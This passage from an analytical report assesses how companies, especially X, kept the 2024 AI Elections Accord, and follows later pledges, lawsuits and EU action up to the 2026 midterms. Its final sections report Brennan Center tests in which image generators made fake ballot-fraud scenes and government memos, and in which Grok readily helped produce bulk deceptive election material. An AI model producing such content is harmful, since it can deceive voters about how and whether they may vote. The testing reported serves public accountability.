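| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Snap | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The later rounds raised OpenAI from five commitments met to eight and Meta from five to six, but did not change Google's or Microsoft's totals. Even excluding those rounds, X is four commitments behind Meta and OpenAI. Its missing reports therefore explain only a small part of the gap, most of which already existed in June 2024.

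Snap is probably the best comparison for X. Both run a social platform with an AI chatbot, and both answered Warner but skipped the other two rounds. Snap told Warner that it did not try to detect whether content was AI-generated, and applied the same rules to all content. It was only considering whether to read C2PA data. The reviewers gave it "partially met" for both detection and technology. Snap did better than X on the commitments that depend less on technical tools. It published a transparency report every six months and blog posts about its approach to deceptive AI election content. It had worked with civil society groups and election authorities on voluntary guidelines for technology companies, and had pledged money and advertising for a public campaign about political deepfakes. For this work, the reviewers gave Snap "met" for transparency, expert engagement and public awareness.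 They gave X "partially met" for all three.

### X's place among all 27 signatories

X was one of five signatories that met only one commitment, alongside Arm, GitHub, Inflection AI and Stability AI. Seven met none: Gen, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, Nota, Trend Micro and Zefr. The other 15 met at least two.

NetApp and Zefr were rated "not met" on all eight commitments because they filed no reports. Warner's office had not contacted Zefr, but Zefr could have reported in the other two rounds. GitHub and Nota were each rated "not met" on seven commitments, LinkedIn on five, and X on three.

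LinkedIn's rating is partly due to the review's method. Microsoft replied for LinkedIn and GitHub, but the reviewers credited the two subsidiaries only with actions that Microsoft attributed to them by name. Microsoft's programmes for training election officials or educating voters therefore did not count towards LinkedIn's rating. LinkedIn was rated "met" for technology and detection because it was automatically labelling images that carried C2PA data.

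Many of the companies rated no higher than X are small or sell products that have little to do with what voters see. Among the large social platforms, X met the fewest commitments.

### What the ratings leave out

The "not met" marks record missing information, so they are weaker evidence about companies' conduct than the label suggests. According to the Brennan Center, 65.5% of the "not met" marks in the separate rounds came from missing reports, and the rest from reports that skipped a commitment. X received 19 of these marks, 16 for the two rounds it missed and three for commitments it left out of its letter. Only those three count in its composite rating.

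The ratings depended heavily on what companies chose to mention. OpenAI got "not met" for assessing its models in the first two rounds, then "met" after it told the Brennan Center about its outside testers and its system cards, which are published accounts of a model's risks and safety tests. OpenAI had been publishing system cards since before the accord existed, but its rating improved only once it reported this work. Microsoft also got "not met", though it would be surprising if it had never evaluated its models for risks.

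Some replies in the third round had little to do with the accord. The Brennan Center had also asked several companies about the White House commitments of 2023, a voluntary pledge on AI safety, and some concentrated on those. In Amazon's reply, Schrantz did not mention elections but described testing and watermarks for the company's Nova models, which were announced in December 2024, after the US vote. The reply still raised Amazon's marks for technology and model assessment from "partially met" to "met".

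In its email, Google referred the Brennan Center to its September entry on the accord and then discussed the White House pledge at length. The reviewers had rated the September entry "partially met" for public awareness, but they rated the email "met" even though it only referred back to that entry. The inconsistency did not affect Google's composite rating, because its reply to Warner had already earned "met" on all eight commitments.

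The ratings also do not reflect how well any of the measures worked. Microsoft got "met" for addressing deceptive content, although its image generator had done badly on voting scenes in an outside test. X got the same mark, its only "met", for its written rules and Community Notes. The reviewers used no outside evidence, so they did not consider the Harris video, which X neither labelled nor removed. X's conduct in 2024 undermines this rating more clearly than any of its others, and X might not have received it if the reviewers had examined enforcement.

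TikTok, unusually, gave the reviewers some enforcement data. Of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024, TikTok said it had found over 97% before anyone reported them. But those rules cover much more than AI fakes, and the percentage doesn't include videos that TikTok missed.

In 2024, the Brennan Center praised the companies for signing the accord but called the pledges "entirely unenforceable", and its 2025 article argued for regulation. But the method of accepting the companies' claims and keeping their best marks would tend to raise the ratings, so hostility is an unlikely explanation for X's poor result. The ratings are good evidence that X reported less than its main peers about work on the commitments, but much weaker evidence of how much work it did.

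### Other reviews of the accord

No other published review appears to rate the signatories one by one on the accord. The nearest equivalent, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scores 16 companies on the White House pledge. X is not among them because it did not sign that pledge. The paper relies on public information from the companies instead of their replies to a questionnaire, so a company can get credit for work it has published even if it ignores a reviewer's email. A similar review of the accord could have avoided some of the problems with the Brennan Center's method.

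The Munich Security Conference, which convened the accord, published an assessment by Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler (2024) in October, before the US election. They concluded that AI disinformation had so far had a negligible impact on the year's elections. They offered four explanations: action by governments and companies, caution among campaigners, voters' settled preferences and scepticism, and the limits of the technology itself. The first included the accord, European regulation and American state laws. Carr and Köhler called what the companies had done "somewhat piecemeal" but thought these efforts had probably made effective AI deceptions harder to create.

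That is plausible for generators that refused to depict candidates. But Carr and Köhler cited no evidence for the effect, and they were writing for the organisation that coordinates the signatories. If ChatGPT refuses a request, that also achieves less when the same person can pay to get the picture from Grok. The Munich Security Conference held a roundtable on the subject in February 2025 with 25 representatives from companies, government, academia and civil society. Its AI Elections Accord page describes the meeting but does not assess whether the companies kept their promises.

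Writers outside the industry focused more on the accord's design. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) called the commitments "an admirable start" but criticised the lack of concrete benchmarks. It judged the transparency terms weak compared with the Santa Clara Principles, which call for social media companies to publish figures on enforcement and on the accuracy of automated decisions. It also criticised X for making access to its data prohibitively expensive for researchers, and Meta for closing CrowdTangle, a tool they had used to study its platforms. X's Community Notes files are free, but researchers can't use them to find out how often X enforces its rules.

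Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also saw access to data as a problem after the 2024 elections. They wanted platforms to be required to share specific data on harmful disinformation campaigns (Stockwell, 2025, *Lessons Learned*).

Senator Warner complained in August 2024 about how little the companies said on enforcement, but he later gave the accord some credit. In letters to technology companies in March 2026, Warner (2026) described the accord and C2PA as imperfect and no substitute for federal legislation, but counted them, along with state laws, among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before that year's midterms. This is modest praise, because there were few other interventions to compare the accord with.

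## Voluntary election pledges after the accord, 2025 to 2026

The companies' commitments under the accord expired at the end of 2024. By August 2026, Lawrence Norden, vice president for elections and government at the Brennan Center, could no longer find the accord's website and knew of no recent reporting on how the companies were doing. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the political environment had changed a lot and had let many companies avoid accountability.

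### The argument over pledges

Critics had worried about this since 2024, because the accord has no enforcement terms or benchmarks. The Brennan Center wants future accords to require progress reports, have auditors check them, and give civil society groups a role. The companies would pay for the audits through a common fund, which should make an auditor less dependent on the company it examines.

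If the accord had required reporting, X would have had to tell the public whether it ever finished the AI labels it was working on in June 2024. But a voluntary accord binds only the companies that sign it, and X might well not have signed a stricter one. The accord's loose wording was probably part of the reason 27 companies joined.

Companies' records on the 2023 White House commitments suggest the problem goes beyond elections. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. Some of them may have good security they don't discuss, so a low score can reflect secrecy, as can a "not met" from the Brennan Center. The researchers concluded that companies making public commitments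 should also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet them.

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that companies can agree on them much faster than legislatures can pass laws. The accord was ready within the first seven weeks of 2024 and applied in dozens of countries at once. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on election deepfakes.

Governments sometimes acted quickly. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice with AI. Days later the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, as Tuquero (2024) recounts in *‘Not the AI election’*. Sixteen states also enacted AI legislation. The federal ban came before the companies signed the accord, and the commission could act that fast because it only had to apply an existing robocall law. This supports giving regulators powers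 in advance more than it supports expecting Congress to act quickly.

A second defence is that AI fakes did not visibly decide any of the big elections of 2024, so a modest pledge was a proportionate response. Public fear does seem to have exceeded the evidence. *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper on generative AI and elections, cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content, while Meta estimated that AI content made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation.

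But the pledge may not be why the year was quiet, and AI tools have improved since. Fakes can also do harm without changing an election result. Norden said that about 30% of election officials in the Brennan Center's regular polls report threats, abuse or harassment because of their work, and he blamed false conspiracy theories for much of it. Nobody has measured how much is due to AI.

Free speech is the defenders' best argument. If a platform faces penalties for hosting deceptive fakes but none for deleting jokes, it will delete many jokes as well. The Harris video, which its creator had labelled a parody, is a good example. Critics can reply that requiring labels, or data about a file's origin, restricts speech much less than a ban. American courts have since tested some of these laws, partly because X sued.

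### X's lawsuits against state laws

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, after Musk's post of the Harris video led Governor Gavin Newsom to promise action. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content in the period around a vote. AB 2839 let candidates and others sue people who distributed such content. Kohls, the video's creator, challenged both laws, and X sued separately over AB 2655 that November.

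Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento struck down both laws in August 2025. X won its challenge to AB 2655 because Mendez found that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not need to decide the free speech question, and Congress could remove the conflict by amending Section 230. He struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment, which is a bigger problem for lawmakers because neither Congress nor a state can override it by passing a law. X also sued Minnesota in April 2025 over a law that makes it a crime to share certain deepfakes before an election with the aim of influencing the result.

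An older case, which didn't involve deepfakes, is more relevant to the Brennan Center's idea of required reporting. In 2023 X challenged a California law, AB 587, that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court sided with X in September 2024, finding that the reports would probably force companies to express views on controversial subjects. In a February 2025 settlement, California agreed not to enforce that part of the law. A law that required only numbers, such as how many AI videos a platform had labelled, might fare better, but X would probably challenge it in court.

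California has had more success so far with a law aimed at companies that make AI tools. Its AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires them to attach provenance data to the images their tools generate and to offer the public free detection tools. This makes much of the accord's first commitment a legal duty.

As Norden told Hendrix, the law has a gap because it does not require one company's data to be readable by another company's tool. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't looking for the labels. Gemini was the exception among those the Brennan Center tested after the law took effect. It read the metadata, got better at recognising AI images, and was more careful to flag uncertainty. Provenance data still helped only if others read it, as OpenAI had warned Warner in 2024.

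### European action against X

The European Commission has stronger powers over X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, which lets it fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. X left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, but it must comply with the Act for as long as it operates in the EU.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision of this kind under the Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its public ad archive was inadequate, and that it had not given researchers proper access to public data. None of these findings concerned election deepfakes, but the one on data access is relevant to the accord because outsiders need such access to check what a platform does about fakes.

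When the Commission opened its proceedings against X in December 2023, it also set out to examine how X handled information manipulation and risks to elections, including whether Community Notes worked. The 2025 fine left those questions undecided. In January 2026 the Commission opened a further investigation into Grok, prompted mainly by sexualised images of real people. European law therefore applies to the conduct that X's accord signature was supposed to cover, but X's fine was for other conduct.

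### What companies planned for the 2026 midterms

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies again on 16 March 2026. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), a release from his office, lists 17 recipients. Nine had signed the accord, if TikTok's US business counts as TikTok. The other eight were xAI, Midjourney, Cohere, Canva, Synthesia, Bluesky, Pinterest and Reddit. X was not on the list, but xAI had bought it in March 2025, so Warner may have meant one letter to cover both.

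Warner listed measures he wanted and invited the companies to commit to them publicly, whereas in 2024 he had asked them questions. The list is much more specific than the accord. For instance, he asked AI companies to write labelling requirements into their licences, so that businesses reselling a model would also have to label its output. Such a clause would have been useful in 2024, when Grok's images came from a model that Black Forest Labs had built. He also asked platforms to screen uploads for provenance data and to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules, which would let reviewers check platforms' claims about what they had caught.

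The politics had also become more awkward. A week before Warner's letter, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, had released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate, so a platform that labelled such videos would be labelling the work of a major party. AI companies were also facing accusations of bias against conservatives. In May, according to MeriTalk, House members Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would keep both political bias and false election information out of their answers. In June, a group of civil society organisations warned in an open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), that court rulings and redrawn districts had left many people unsure where and how to vote, making false voting information more dangerous.

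Some of the companies did publish plans. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, surveyed them in June:

- OpenAI had arranged to use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works and election results from the Associated Press. It was adding both C2PA metadata and SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to generated media, and it had decided not to take political advertisements during the campaign.
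- Anthropic was showing banners that sent users to Democracy Works' voting guide, and it published results from tests of how its models responded to attempts at election misuse. It doesn't make image, audio or video generators.
- Google described its watermarks and a YouTube tool that lets politicians find AI copies of their likeness. It did not discuss safeguards against making deceptive content with its own generators.
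- Meta covered labels on AI content and advertising, but gave no information about safeguards on Meta AI.

Microsoft, which had made detailed promises before 2024, had apparently not updated them. Snap and ElevenLabs had election policies. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, and cited a San Francisco Standard report that xAI's chatbot would readily endorse candidates. Several companies had published their 2024 plans later in the year, so June was a little early to judge.

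The companies disclosed less in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, when even X answered Warner. Their statements are still self-reports, and each company chose its own topics. Google and Meta did not mention the safeguards on their image generators, where outside testers found problems.

### The 2026 image tests

The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026, and all six produced fake election material, including realistic scenes of ballot fraud and an invented government memo about ineligible voters. The center repeated the tests in October and found real safety improvements at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*).

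That company was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring, when its faster version was less strict than its slower one. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that by October ChatGPT answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and the slower version refused outright to make a fake Homeland Security memo.

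Google's and Meta's safeguards weakened. Gemini's images no longer had the visible watermark they had carried in the spring. An invisible watermark remained, but the images had become more realistic, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake executive order restricting mail voting, with some garbled text, after refusing the same request in April. The other three generators changed little. One of the six may be Runway's, which in the first round had produced a ballot-tampering scene without the ballots.

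The October results don't directly contradict the "met" marks that Google and Meta had received for risk-reducing technology, because the accord had expired and did not stop companies from weakening safeguards after 2024. In 2024, the accord would have covered Meta AI's fake order, which could mislead people about how they may vote.

Grok did worst in another part of the study. Norden told Hendrix that most chatbots refused when researchers asked for help producing deceptive election material in bulk, but Grok complied. At first its responses included a remark that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. In later runs it complied without the remark. Norden suspected that Grok was drawing on xAI's published instructions for it, which list forbidden uses but don't mention elections. That omission fits Bernard's finding that xAI had no clear election policy, and it would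 be easy to fix.

The chatbots did better at rejecting falsehoods in conversation. All six that the Brennan Center tested disputed every election conspiracy theory put to them, even under pressure, though Norden had expected them to give in to persistent users. But half of the responses contained an error or a bad citation, partly because the chatbots linked to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

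These tests are small and can't show how often anyone made such images to deceive voters, but they may have prompted OpenAI to make ChatGPT safer. The Brennan Center contacted the main AI companies on the day it published the study in August, and ChatGPT was safer by October. OpenAI may have been planning the change anyway, but outside research had already led Microsoft to tighten Copilot in 2024.

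### The last weeks of the campaign

On 20 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* on a letter in which senior Democrats on the congressional committees that oversee intelligence and elections asked social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content. Warner, Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle signed the letter. They urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their efforts in the final days before the midterms, according to Padilla's release, carried by Targeted News Service.

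Warner told reporters the next day that he had sent "a fairly testy letter", probably the same one, to 25 large technology companies. He said they had promised to take down or clearly label AI election fakes, and "They have hugely failed at this", as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*. That was much harsher than his verdict in March. If he had the accord in mind, he overstated what the companies had promised, even though he had followed the accord from the beginning. This suggests that such pledges can sound firmer to the public than they are.

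On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Some company defences worked that month. OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to try to place almost 100 invented news stories in outlets around the world, although some had already been published.

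X was still where many false claims spread. By 26 October NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms. X accounted for 57% of the appearances, and 17 of the claims started there, EconoTimes reported. NewsGuard did not establish that AI was behind all the claims. X's posts are easier to search than most platforms' content, which may raise its share, but the gap between X and the other platforms is large.

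X had stood out in 2024 for relying on its users to catch fakes, but this was much less unusual by the midterms, as other platforms had moved closer to its approach. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme and adopt Community Notes. In August 2026 a group of lawmakers wrote to Meta about the change, asking how its staff and budget for election integrity compared with 2020 and 2024, according to Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, reviewed six large platforms and found a general shift from professional fact-checkers and safety teams to automated systems and users.

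Companies could ignore all of these letters with little consequence because the Democrats who wrote most of them were in the minority. On 3 January 2027, Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas. A committee could then demand the enforcement figures that X left out of its 2024 letter. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that lawmakers have announced, including on platforms and elections.
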